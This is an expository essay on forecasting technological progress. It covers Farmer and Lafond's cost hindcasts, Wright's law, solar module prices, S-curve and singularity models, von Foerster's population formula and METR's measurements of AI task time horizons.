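Farmer and Lafond's transistor series has 38 yearly prices, a drift of −0.50 and a K of 0.24. Over ten years the drift adds up to −5, so the central forecast is that the price falls by a factor of e^5, or about 148. The table gives the uncertainty for a forecaster who has the whole record and for one who estimates the same drift and K from only five yearly changes.

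| | 37 yearly changes | 5 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the price to halve, before corrections | 1.3 to 1.5 years | 1.1 to 1.8 years |
| A | 12.7 | 30 |
| One standard deviation, before corrections | 2.35 times either way | 3.7 times |
| One standard deviation, with autocorrelation | 3.2 times | 5.5 times |
| 95% range, with both corrections | 10 times | 115 times |

The corrected figures in the right-hand column are rough, since the autocorrelation formula is only approximate for short records, but the two forecasters' ranges still differ greatly. The first forecaster can say that the price of transistors will almost certainly fall by a factor of between 14 and 1,500. The second forecaster's range is 1.3 to 17,000, which is so wide that it says little more than that the price will probably fall.

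Dividing the error in log cost by the size of the drift gives the approximate error in the date. For the long transistor record, one standard deviation at ten years, allowing for autocorrelation, is 1.15, and 1.15 / 0.50 = 2.3 years. Transistors are therefore forecast to become 148 times cheaper in ten years, give or take 2.3. For solar modules, with a drift of −0.10 and a K of 0.15, the date error for a ten-year forecast is more than seven years.

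Technologies that improve faster also tend to be noisier, so fast progress does not guarantee a precise date. Across the improving technologies, the noise K was about 0.02 plus three quarters of the yearly rate of improvement. A typical technology improving as fast as transistors would have a K of 0.40 and an error of nearly four years in the forecast date.

### How well the errors matched the theory

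Farmer and Lafond collected 66 cost series, chosen mainly because the data were available, and dropped 13 whose improvement was not statistically significant. They class 39 of the remaining 53 as chemicals, a group that includes metals such as aluminium. Many of the chemical series come from a book that the Boston Consulting Group published in 1972. The other 14 include computer memory, wind turbines, DNA sequencing, Japanese beer and American milk.

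For each technology, they took five yearly changes, forecast every later year in the series, then moved forward a year and repeated the process. This yields 8,212 possible forecasts, of which they kept the 6,391 that were for no more than twenty years ahead. Long series produce far more forecasts than short ones. By their counting rule, milk alone, with 79 years of data, supplies a fifth of the 6,391. However, the results did not change much when they gave every technology equal weight, or when they dropped half the technologies at random.

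The errors grew with the forecasting distance almost exactly as A predicts, but without autocorrelation the theory predicted squared errors only about half as large as the real ones. Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 because it made the predicted errors match the real ones, although the average θ they measured in the individual series was only about 0.25. The 0.63 is therefore partly a correction factor, and it may be compensating for other faults in the model. Still, with this single value the theory matched the size of the errors at nearly all twenty distances, and the distribution of the errors came close to the predicted one. To check whether the remaining differences could be chance, Farmer and Lafond simulated 10,000 datasets. Between 16 and 21 per cent of these deviated from the predicted distribution by more than the real data did, depending on how they measured the deviation.

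More than eleven years ahead, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few series are long enough to test this well. Errors shrank as m, the amount of past data used, rose from 4 to 16, by about as much as they should if each technology's drift stays constant. This is good evidence for extending a long trend, at least among technologies like these.

### What the hindcasts leave out

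The 13 dropped series include crude oil, petrol, corn, cane sugar and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose by about 14 per cent a year in the sample. Dropping them makes sense for a study of improving technologies, but the measured errors then exclude the risk of picking a technology that fails to improve. Farmer and Lafond also applied the test to each complete series. A forecaster in year six would not have had the later data, and would have made some forecasts for technologies that improved early and then stopped. The true errors are therefore probably somewhat larger. The database is also biased toward improving technologies, because its compilers took many of the series from published studies of falling costs.

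The hindcasts include several breaks in trend, but Farmer and Lafond conclude that these are not common or large enough to ruin forecasting in general. A single break can still make a forecast very wrong. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* reports that the number of components on a chip doubled every year at first and every two years later, which cut ten years' growth from a factor of 1,024 to a factor of 32.

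Quality also changes. A modern television does far more than one from 1950, so its price understates the progress. Some of the added cost of nuclear and coal power went toward making plants cleaner and safer. Farmer and Lafond suspect that adjusting for quality would make the forecasts more accurate, but it would have left them with very little data.

The largest gap for anyone forecasting a singularity is that all 66 series track the cost of things people could already make, not the arrival of new capabilities. Every large fall in transistor prices required inventions that nobody had made at the time of the forecast, yet the total fall was still predictable to within a stated error. This supports the extrapolators, because it shows that unforeseen ideas can add up to a steady trend. But as with Kurzweil's computing paradigms, the inventions all improved something that already worked.

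### Wright's law

In a time trend, costs fall simply because years pass. Theodore Wright, who studied aircraft production, proposed in 1936 that they fall because manufacturers gain experience. Under Wright's law, every doubling of cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, cuts the unit cost by the same percentage:

y = y_0 + ωx

where x is the logarithm of cumulative production. For solar modules, Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, put ω at −0.38. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, each doubling has gone with a price fall of 23 per cent.

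Nagy and colleagues compared six laws of this kind in hindcasts on 62 technologies. Wright's law forecast best, and the plain time trend was nearly as accurate. Forecast errors differed about ten times as much between technologies as between laws. One law, which combined time and cumulative production, fitted the past well, but its forecast errors were so large and erratic that Nagy and colleagues removed it from the comparison. This is overfitting, which can happen when a formula has more numbers to adjust and so matches accidents in the old data that won't recur.

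Lafond and colleagues then tested Wright's law on 51 technologies using the random-walk method. They gave it a big advantage by supplying the actual later production figures, which a real forecaster would not have, but it beat the time trend only slightly. Devendra Sahal had pointed out the reason in 1979: if cumulative production grows exponentially, Wright's law and the time trend are equivalent. The drift μ then equals ω times the growth rate of production. For solar modules, ω was −0.380 and the growth rate was 0.318, which gives a drift of −0.121, the same as the estimate made directly from prices. Real production fluctuates, but adding up all past output smooths out the fluctuations.

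The choice between the laws matters when production departs from its trend. If making panels makes them cheaper, a government can bring a price forward by buying more panels, and a slump in orders will delay it. The time trend implies neither effect. Lafond and colleagues caution that nobody has established the causal link, and cheaper products also sell better, which would produce the same correlation. To predict a date with Wright's law, a forecaster must also forecast production. Even with the same learning rate, *The structure of technological learning* (2026) obtains materially different cost projections for electrolysers, which use electricity to make hydrogen from water, depending on how far experience with one design or in one region lowers costs elsewhere.

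### Solar modules since 2013

Farmer and Lafond used 33 yearly changes in solar module prices to forecast later prices, starting from $0.82 per watt in 2013. In 2013 dollars, their central forecast comes to about $0.25 per watt for 2025 and $0.15 for 2030. The range within one standard deviation of the 2025 forecast is $0.11 to $0.56. They estimated a roughly 5 per cent chance that modules would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013.

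How accurate this forecast has been depends on where one buys the modules. *The factors shaping Chinese module prices* (Shaw, 2026) gives China's record-low prices from 2024 and 2025, and S&P Global (2026) compares American prices with European and Chinese ones.

| Price per watt | At the time | In 2013 dollars, roughly | Central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| China, 2025 | $0.07 to $0.09 | $0.05 to $0.07 | $0.25 |
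| Europe and China, early 2026 | about $0.11 | $0.08 | $0.22 |
| United States, early 2026 | $0.34 | $0.25 | $0.22 |

The forecast should be compared with European module prices, not the American price, which matches it almost exactly. Farmer and Lafond's data came from market research on average selling prices, and Our World in Data's *Solar photovoltaic module price* (2025) continues the series with European prices. These are between one and two standard deviations below the central forecast, but still inside the 95 per cent range. According to EVWind's *Average LCOE for photovoltaics (PV) stood at $0.044/kWh in 2023, IRENA says* (2024), European module prices fell by 93 per cent between December 2009 and December 2023. That is about 17 per cent a year, compared with a long-run trend of 10 per cent.

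Some of that fall did not come from technical progress. Shaw reports that Chinese manufacturers were selling below cost. *China to Cancel VAT Export Rebates for Solar Products From April* (Liu, 2026) reports that China then announced it would cancel its export tax rebate for solar products from April 2026. Buyers rushed to order before the deadline, and Chinese spot prices rose by more than 30 per cent in January, according to pv magazine's *China PV module prices expected to hit $0.12/W in H2* (2026), although the panels were no worse than in December. A forecaster whose data ended in 2025 would have started from an unusually low price, and one whose data ran a month longer would have started from a noticeably higher one.

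The price of solar electricity has followed the module price less closely. Nagy and colleagues forecast 6 cents per kilowatt-hour for home systems in 2020 and 2 cents in 2030 (expected range 0.4 to 11 cents). They put large plants at about two thirds of the cost of home systems, so their trend implies a little over 2 cents for large plants in 2025. *Renewable power generation costs in 2025* (Dardour, Ayres and Zamora, 2026), a report for the International Renewable Energy Agency, gives the actual figure as 4.4 cents, 89 per cent lower than in 2010. That is well within the expected error, and inflation explains part of the gap.

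But the cost did not fall between 2024 and 2025, and the agency expects slower declines up to 2035. A complete large plant now costs about $667 per kilowatt. Modules cost ten or eleven cents a watt, so even free modules would reduce that by only about a sixth. The rest goes on things like mounting, wiring and labour. Farmer and Lafond warned in 2015 that these other costs were falling more slowly than module costs.

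The original comparison has turned out largely as they expected. They thought solar would probably overtake its competitors within ten to twenty years, and Dardour and colleagues found that over 90 per cent of the large renewable projects completed in 2025 produced power more cheaply than the cheapest new fossil-fuel plant. Solar still needs storage to supply power around the clock, which brings its cost at good sites to just under 8.5 cents.

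Farmer and Lafond's extrapolation of solar production has done much worse than their price forecast. In an appendix, they calculated that solar would supply 20 per cent of the world's energy in 2027 if it kept growing at 42.5 per cent a year. This figure will be far too high, as will Kurzweil's solar forecast for the same year. They gave no error estimate for it and noted that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential.

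### High R² and two data points

Kurzweil printed a different measure of quality, R², beside his exponential fits. It runs from 0 to 1 and is usually read as the share of the variation in the data that the fitted curve explains. In *The Singularity Myth*, a review of Kurzweil's book *The Singularity Is Near*, the physicist and forecaster Modis (2006) complained that R² proves very little. He drew a steeply rising trend next to a nearly flat line and got an R² of 1.000, because R² calculated from a correlation measures only whether two trends rise together, not whether they coincide.

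The problem remains even with the best-fitting line. Suppose the logarithm of some quantity grows with the square of time, so its growth rate keeps rising. A straight line fitted to that logarithm has an R² of 0.94 and looks excellent on a chart, but at the last data point, where the extrapolation begins, its slope is only half the true growth rate.

Modis preferred either the sum of squared differences or chi-square per degree of freedom, which compares the misses with the expected measurement error. Either would show that his flat line fits poorly. But both measure how well a curve fits the data used to draw it, and the overfitted law in Nagy and colleagues' comparison would have done well on such a test. A hindcast is harder to pass because it tests the curve on data that were not used to fit it.

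Modis had a more damaging complaint about the data behind Kurzweil's charts of milestones in the history of the universe. Most of the data came from Modis's own articles, and one of his fourteen sets of dates consisted of his own guesses. Kurzweil added a fifteenth set, which was an average of thirteen of the others, and counted all fifteen as independent sources. A measure of fit can't detect that dates are guesses or that sources depend on one another.

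In *Singular Simplicity*, the philosopher Nordmann (2008) criticised a trend based on hardly any data. In 2002 people could send a computer 2 bits a minute through a brain-machine interface, which turns brain signals into commands. By 2006 they could send 40 bits, or five letters, a minute. The argument he criticised was that, at that rate of progress, these interfaces would be as fast as speech by 2020.

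A straight line and an exponential both fit two points exactly. The straight line gives 173 bits a minute in 2020, or about 22 letters. The exponential multiplies by 20 every four years, passes speech around 2013, and gives 1.4 million bits a minute in 2020, or about 180,000 letters. Farmer and Lafond's method could not put an error on either forecast, because a single change is enough to estimate the drift but not the volatility, K.

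Nordmann's main objection was that sending the bits took great concentration, and that removing this limit would require knowing far more about how particular thoughts correspond to brain processes. The 2020 date passed without an interface as fast as speech. In 2021 Frank Willett and colleagues at Stanford reported that a paralysed man with electrodes in his brain could write 90 characters a minute by imagining the movements of handwriting. At Nordmann's eight bits a letter, that is 720 bits a minute, about four times the straight-line forecast and thousands of times less than the exponential one. In 2023 they reported 62 words a minute from a woman attempting to speak, compared with about 160 in ordinary conversation. Both systems decoded the brain's commands to the hand or mouth, which did not require the theory of thoughts that Nordmann had considered necessary.

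## Deciding whether growth will continue, level off or speed up

Growth that has looked exponential for decades may stay exponential, level off, or speed up. The outcome depends largely on how a quantity's size affects its own growth, and a single equation describes several of these cases.

### One equation for three kinds of growth

Let W be the accumulated knowledge about some technology, and suppose it grows at the rate

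dW/dt = cW^p

where c is a constant and p measures how much existing knowledge helps people to produce more. If p is 1, twice the knowledge brings twice the yearly additions, so the percentage growth rate stays at c and W grows exponentially. If p is below 1, twice the knowledge brings less than twice the additions. W keeps growing, but its percentage growth rate falls. If p is above 1, the percentage growth rate climbs as W grows, and each doubling takes less time than the one before.

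With p above 1, W reaches infinity on a definite date, which makes the curve a finite-time singularity. To find the date, divide both sides by W^p and integrate from a starting value W₀:

1/W^(p−1) = 1/W₀^(p−1) − (p − 1)ct

As W grows without limit, the left-hand side shrinks to zero. The right-hand side reaches zero at

t = 1 / [(p − 1)g]

where g is the growth rate at the start, cW₀^(p−1). If p is 2 and g is 10 per cent a year, infinity is ten years away. The table compares three quantities that all start at 1 and grow at first by 10 per cent a year.

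| Years | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | 1.56 | 1.65 | 2 |
| 9 | 2.10 | 2.46 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 2.24 | 2.69 | 100 |
| 10 | 2.25 | 2.72 | infinite |
| 50 | 12.25 | 148 | |

When p is only slightly above 1, the curve takes a long time to reach infinity, and its early data look almost the same as exponential growth. With p at 1.1 and the same start, the curve reaches infinity after 100 years, and growth over the first ten years averages 10.5 per cent a year instead of 10. If the technology were as noisy as Farmer and Lafond's cost series, ten years of data would give its average growth rate only to within about three percentage points, which is too imprecise to show whether the curve was heading for infinity.

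No real quantity becomes infinite, so in practice p above 1 means that growth accelerates until something outside the equation stops it. In Princeton CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, the computer scientist Ed Felten writes that virtually nothing in nature or society grows faster than exponentially. A reader replied that human population had done so for most of history, with growth rates rising from about 0.001 per cent a year to 0.01, then 0.1, then 1. The reader agreed that growth must eventually hit a limit, but thought the useful question was whether it could reach 10 or 100 per cent a year first. That seems right, because most people would call growth of 100 per cent a year a singularity whether or not the curve went to infinity.

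### Where Kurzweil's exponential comes from

Kurzweil included a small model of this kind in his 2001 essay. W is the world's knowledge of how to build computers, and V is the computing power that a fixed sum buys. He assumed that computing power is proportional to knowledge, V = C₁W, and that knowledge grows in proportion to computing power, dW/dt = C₂V, because engineers use computers to design computers. Substituting one into the other gives

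dW/dt = C₁C₂W

which is the general equation with p equal to 1. He gets an exponential because he assumed that V is proportional to W.

Kurzweil called this assumption conservative because innovations tend to multiply each other's effects. For example, a better circuit and a better processor design each raise the speed by their own factor. Taken literally, though, his remark implies growth that is faster than exponential. If W counts innovations and each one multiplies V by the same factor, V's percentage growth rate is proportional to dW/dt, which is itself proportional to V. The result is dV/dt = kV², where k is a constant. The exponent p is then 2, and computing power becomes infinite on a definite date. If instead each further gain in speed takes more knowledge than the last, as it would with falling research productivity, p drops below 1 and growth slows. A forecaster can't determine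 from the model which of these is true.

His second model tries to explain why computing power had grown faster than exponentially. Spending on computation also grows, at a rate k, and multiplies the production of knowledge:

dW/dt = ce^(kt)W

The solution is

W = W₀ × exp[(c/k)(e^(kt) − 1)]

This is a true double exponential, because the exponent itself contains an exponential. Kurzweil's printed result is different:

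V = a × (b^(ct))^(dt)

He called this a double exponential too, but raising a power to a power multiplies the exponents, so it is only a constant raised to t². Its growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, while that of a double exponential rises by a fixed percentage.

The slip has little effect on his dates, because the formula he fitted to his 49 machines has the correct double-exponential form. On a t² curve with the same growth rates in 1900 and 2000, $1,000 would buy the computing power of all human brains in about 2056 instead of 2049, and neither curve ever becomes infinite.

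A more serious problem is that Kurzweil's formula, though it fits the twentieth-century data, doesn't match the model he uses to explain it. In the formula, the growth rate of computing power rises by a factor of 3.4 per century, or 1.2 per cent a year. According to the model, spending on computation should grow at the same rate. But it grew far faster, from almost nothing to a huge industry within a few decades. If spending had affected growth as the model says, computing power would have accelerated much more sharply than it did.

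### Why an S-curve looks exponential at first

The logistic equation adds a ceiling, M, to exponential growth:

dX/dt = aX(1 − X/M)

Far below the ceiling, the bracket is almost 1 and X grows exponentially at the rate a. When X is half of M, the percentage growth rate has halved, and it falls to zero at the ceiling. The solution is an S-curve:

X = M / (1 + e^(−a(t − t₀)))

where t₀ is the date at which X reaches half the ceiling.

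Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, calculated how far an S-curve falls below the exponential it starts out as. When the S-curve has reached a share f of its ceiling, the exponential is higher than the S-curve by a fraction f/(1 − f). The gap is 11 per cent at a tenth of the ceiling, 15 per cent at 13 per cent, and 100 per cent at half. He thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 per cent.

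With real data they might not. The table shows three quantities that start at 1 and double every two years at first.

| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 1,000 | Ceiling of 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 32 | 31 | 32 |
| 14 | 128 | 114 | 128 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 506 | 1,023 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 970 | 31,728 |
| 40 | 1,048,576 | 999 | 511,857 |

After ten years and five doublings, the lower ceiling of 1,000 has reduced the total by only 3 per cent. In Farmer and Lafond's data, random shocks to a technology improving this fast would typically be nearly 30 per cent in a single year and a factor of about 3.5 over twenty years. So even at year 20, when the ceiling has cut the total in half, random shocks could explain the shortfall.

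### Modis's forecasts of levelling off

Modis believes that every natural growth process that looks exponential eventually turns out to be an S-curve. He also argues that the ceilings are close, because a growing quantity starts to affect society seriously only when it has reached roughly a tenth of its ceiling. On this view, anything that already has a serious effect can grow only about seven to fourteen times more, far too little for a singularity.

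He supports the one-tenth rule with three cases: American oil production, world population and the number of transistors on a chip. For transistors he had to assume the ceiling. He expected at most three more doublings from 2012, which put the 2012 count at an eighth of its final level. Intel's Poulson processor of 2012 had 3.1 billion transistors, so the ceiling would be about 25 billion. The best circuit of 2022 had more than four times that number. Computers plainly mattered to society by 2012, when the count was less than 3 per cent of what it reached ten years later.

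Several of his other forecasts have also come due.

| Modis's forecast | What happened |
|---|---|
| Transistors per chip will rise at most eightfold from 2012 | They rose 37-fold by 2022, or 18-fold if one counts the two joined halves of the best circuit separately |
| US economic growth will slow progressively from 2013 | It averaged about 2.5 per cent a year in 2013–2024, up from 1.8 per cent in 2001–2012 |
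| Internet use will level off at 72 per cent of Americans, not much above 67 per cent of the EU and, for about a decade, 33 per cent of everyone else | It passed 90 per cent in the United States and the EU, and was about 60 per cent elsewhere by 2022 |
| AIDS will level off at 2.3 per cent of US deaths (from data up to 1988) | It did so around 1995, then declined as treatment improved |

The AIDS forecast was impressive, since other people were predicting catastrophe at the time. The three failed forecasts were all too low. Modis reported that an S-curve fitted the economy's past three times better than an exponential by chi-square, but his data ended shortly after the financial crisis of 2008, and someone fitting an S-curve can easily mistake a recession for the approach to a ceiling. He was right that a single exponential describes the American economy badly, because growth since 2000 has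 been slower than in the decades after the Second World War. But growth hasn't kept slowing as his curve required.

Modis also fitted both an exponential and an S-curve to 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet. His exponential fit put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with an infinite amount of change by about 2023. He called this fit exponential, but in calendar time it is a finite-time singularity, because each gap between milestones is about half as long as the one before. The S-curve put the next milestone in 2033 and the one after that in 2078. Change has not become infinite, but that doesn't confirm the S-curve. If the AI systems of the early 2020s count as a milestone, they fall about midway between the two forecasts for the next one, 2009 and 2033, and there is no rule for what counts.

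The ceiling can also depend heavily on which years go into the fit. Modis's S-curve for world population from 1900 to 2009 levels off this century at around 10 billion people. When he used data from the year 0 to 2000, he got a ceiling of 1.75 trillion, reached around 2700. He gives an uncertainty of up to 75 per cent either way, which comes nowhere near covering the gap. (He also writes that population had reached 23 per cent of the second ceiling, which would make it about 26 billion, so one of his figures must be wrong. He goes on to cite a calculation that the Earth could support a trillion people, so he seems to have meant the larger one.)

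### Chains of S-curves

Kurzweil argues that a new paradigm takes over before such ceilings stop growth. One of Modis's own examples supports this. In 2012, American oil production looked like an S-curve well past its midpoint, but fracking then roughly doubled the country's annual output.

Modis replies that a chain of small S-curves can form a larger S-curve. For example, chemists discovered the stable elements in four waves over three centuries, until none were left. In his scheme, successive waves last longer until the middle of the large curve, then get shorter. Kurzweil takes the shortening lives of paradigms as a sign of acceleration, but Modis thinks they can mean that the whole process is nearing its end.

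Modis tested his scheme on Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest before its replacement arrived, Vista lasted 57 per cent as long, and he expected Windows 7 to last 53 per cent as long. From this he estimated that the technology was between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted and would reach its end by the late 2020s. But Windows 10 then lasted more than six years before Windows 11 replaced it, about a year longer than XP. How long a product lasts evidently depends on the company's plans as well as on how much room for improvement is left.

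Transport speed is better evidence that a chain can end. Trains replaced horses, and propeller aircraft gave way to jets and rockets. The Wright brothers flew at about 30 miles an hour in 1903, and the crew of Apollo 10 returned from the Moon at nearly 25,000 in 1969, so the top speed of human flight doubled about every seven years. At that rate, astronauts would now travel at about 8 million miles an hour, more than 1 per cent of the speed of light, but nobody has gone much faster than Apollo 10. Ordinary passengers stopped gaining speed even earlier. Airliners cruise no faster today than the Boeing 707 did around 1960, and Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound, retired in 2003 without a successor.

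Aircraft speeds levelled off even though engineers knew how to build faster aircraft, and built some, so the cause wasn't a missing idea. Very fast flight uses a lot of fuel, supersonic aircraft make loud booms over land, and most passengers will pay only so much to save a few hours. A forecaster could also have worked out a physical limit in advance. At about 17,500 miles an hour a craft near the Earth is in orbit, so going faster is little use for travel between places on Earth. Modis expects demand to limit computing too, just as drivers no longer ask for faster cars. That could happen, but so far people have kept finding uses for more computing.

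Kurzweil (2006) set a condition for his own method in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, writing that before extending an exponential, "you have to make sure that the paradigms" that support it are available and will not saturate. A forecaster should therefore be able to name the next paradigm and say why it will work. In 2001 Kurzweil named several candidates for computing, including three-dimensional chips and optical, DNA and quantum computers. None has replaced the ordinary flat chip, although manufacturers now stack some circuits in layers.

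### Placing the ceiling

Defenders of exponential forecasts usually concede that growth must end, but reply that adding a ceiling improves a forecast only if there is a reason to place it at a particular level. A fitted S-curve always has a ceiling, and when the data come from early in the process, noise largely determines its level. People who draw the curve by hand tend to put the present near the middle, which makes a slowdown look imminent. A plain exponential has no ceiling, but it is often accurate for the next few years.

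An exponential forecast that doesn't mention a stopping point still assumes that growth will continue. A company that builds factories on that assumption loses money when demand stops growing. It makes more sense to look for particular limits, such as the number of possible customers or the available fuel, and estimate the level at which each would stop the growth. The forecaster can use the exponential if the predicted event requires a level below these limits, but otherwise has to explain how people will get past them.

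A good physical reason to expect growth to stop can mislead if it applies to the wrong quantity. Kurzweil wrote that Moore's law would end by 2019 because transistors can't be smaller than atoms, and Gordon Moore put the end at around 2015. But the size of atoms limits the width of a transistor, while Moore's law concerns how many transistors a chip contains. Manufacturers have kept raising that number partly by making larger chips and joining several together.

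### The population formula that reached infinity in 2026

The 1960 forecast by von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot is an unusually well documented use of a curve with p above 1. Population models of the time usually assumed that growth slows with crowding, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that people are different because they communicate and cooperate, so a larger population can organise itself better against nature and its growth rate per person should rise with its size.

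They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population and obtained

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The decimal .87 puts the infinity in mid-November 2026. In terms of the general equation, p is 2.01. The formula's growth rate for 1960 is 1.48 per cent, and 1 / (1.01 × 0.0148) gives 67 years, which leads back to the same date. Each doubling takes about half the time that remains.

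The formula differed from the historical estimates by only about 7 per cent on average. According to the paper, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. The forecast seemed to get more accurate as the date came closer.

The table compares the formula's figures with the actual ones. Most of the actual figures are based on United Nations estimates and come from *World Population (2024 and historical)* (2024) and Statistics Times' *World population*.

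| Year | Formula, billions | Actual, billions | Formula's growth rate | Actual growth rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 1.6% | 2.3% |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 | 2.1% | 1.8% |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 | 3.7% | 1.4% |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 | 5.9% | 1.3% |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 | 14% | 1.0% |
| Mid-2026 | 480 | 8.3 | 270% | 0.8% |

For three decades, the world's population was larger than the formula predicted. In 1987 Stuart Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?* that this was still true in 1994, about halfway between the forecast and the date it predicted. But the growth rate had peaked in 1963, three years after the forecast appeared, and by 1980 it was lower than the formula's. Anyone who compared growth rates could have seen the forecast failing more than ten years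 before the total fell behind.

The mechanism was partly right, since technology did advance as the population grew, and food production kept up well enough for growth to continue. But the formula left out people's choice to have fewer children. Modis suggests that they chose this because rising living standards gave them other things they would rather do. Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, puts the world's birth rate at roughly half its 1960 level. According to the United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* (2024), the average number of births per woman fell from 3.31 in 1990 to 2.25.

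Von Foerster may have intended something like this. Rocha (2026), who had discussed the work with him, describes it in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* as a tongue-in-cheek demonstration that past data can't predict a system that regulates itself. The 1960 article called for a "peoplo-stat", a kind of thermostat for population, and calculated that a stable population would require about half the birth rate of the time, or slightly more than two children per family. Both figures are close to today's.

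The exponent p can also change. Yakovenko's *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions* refitted the population record from 10,000 BCE to 2023. Growth was exponential at first, at about 0.03 per cent a year, then gradually became faster than exponential. From around 1700 it followed a curve like von Foerster's that reaches infinity in 2030. A forecaster in 1700 who estimated p from the previous thousands of years of data would have got the wrong value for the growth that followed.

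Plotting the growth rate against the size of the quantity makes such changes easier to see. The rate stays level for an exponential and rises for faster-than-exponential growth (p above 1). For a logistic curve, it falls in a straight line and reaches zero at the ceiling. World population grew by 2.28 per cent in 1963, when it was 3.2 billion, and by 1.39 per cent in 2000, when it was 6.17 billion. A straight line through those two points reaches zero at 10.8 billion.

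That is close to the United Nations projection of a peak of about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s. More recently, the economist Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and a colleague estimated a peak of 9 billion in 2056, as Red Star News (红星新闻, 2026) described in *New study*. The method gave a sensible answer in 2000 because the growth rate had already fallen by almost two fifths. The same plot would have shown no ceiling in 1963, when the growth rate was still rising.

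## A worked forecast of the length of task AI can finish

METR, a Californian nonprofit that tests AI systems, rates them by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need. It calls this measure a time horizon. The data suit a worked forecast because they go back to 2019 and use a unit that people outside the field can understand, such as a month of work.

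### How METR computes a time horizon

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering and AI research, and a computer can mark most of them. People with the relevant skills attempt the tasks, with extra pay for speed or success. METR takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed as the task's length, which limits the effect of one very slow person. The geometric mean of one hour and nine hours is three hours, while the ordinary average is five. AI systems then try the same tasks. The horizon is based on how long the tasks take people, so a system may finish a five-hour task in minutes.

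AI systems fail more often on longer tasks. For each system, METR fits a logistic curve to this decline:

P = 1 / (1 + (t/H)^β)

P is the chance of success, t is the task's length in human time, and β sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals H, P is one half, so H is the 50 per cent time horizon. The same curve gives a horizon for any other success rate. According to tdko, a commenter on the forum LessWrong, GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes at 50 per cent and 25 minutes at 80 per cent. Those two points give a β of about 0.8, so GPT-5 would have roughly a one-in-four chance of finishing an eight-hour task.

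### From seven months to four

In METR's first results, from March 2025, the length of task AI could finish rose from two seconds for GPT-2 in 2019 to about 50 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. That is a 1,500-fold increase, or ten and a half doublings in six years. METR put the doubling time at about seven months.

In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* revised the estimates, using 228 tasks instead of 170.

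| Models included | Doubling time, 2025 tasks | Doubling time, revised tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The long-run figure stayed the same partly because METR reused its old estimates for the earliest models. For recent models the doubling time fell by about a fifth, mainly because of the change in tasks. The estimated horizon fell by 57 per cent for one version of GPT-4 and rose by 55 per cent for GPT-5, which makes the line between the older model and the newer one steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty.

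The long tasks are the weakest part of the data. The revised set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had measured human times for only 5 of them and used estimates for the rest. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, tested how much errors in the human times matter. The doubling time moved by less than 10 per cent in every version of the analysis, while the horizons themselves could move by a factor of 2.3 either way. An error that stretches every task's time by the same factor changes all the horizons by that factor but leaves the doubling time the same. The doubling time would change if the error grew with task length, which could happen if METR gave its hardest tasks to its best people. ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to check this.

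Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any more difficult for AI systems. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one therefore takes much less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models passed through the easier range around 2024, so some of the apparent acceleration may come from measuring progress by task length. That can't explain all of it, because on the revised tasks the horizon rose from 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 320 for Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, a doubling every 3.7 months in the harder range.

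Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested for the acceleration by hindcasting with eight kinds of curve on four measures of AI ability, including METR's. On three of the measures, two separate straight lines did best, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for all other models. (For METR's series, the lines run through the logarithms.) Reasoning models improved two to three times faster than the others. On the fourth measure, a set of machine-learning puzzles that allows five attempts and no outside tools, the researchers found no acceleration. Several curves that keep speeding up also did well on the first three, so the data don't show whether AI switched once to a faster exponential or is still accelerating.

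### The newest measurements

By early 2026 the test had become almost too easy to measure the best models. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, had a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95 per cent interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The forecaster Cotra (2026) noted in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that it solved, at least some of the time, 14 of 19 software tasks estimated at more than eight hours. When a model fails so few tasks, METR has little data for locating the point where success drops to half. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) described even the expanded set of tasks as "nearly saturated".

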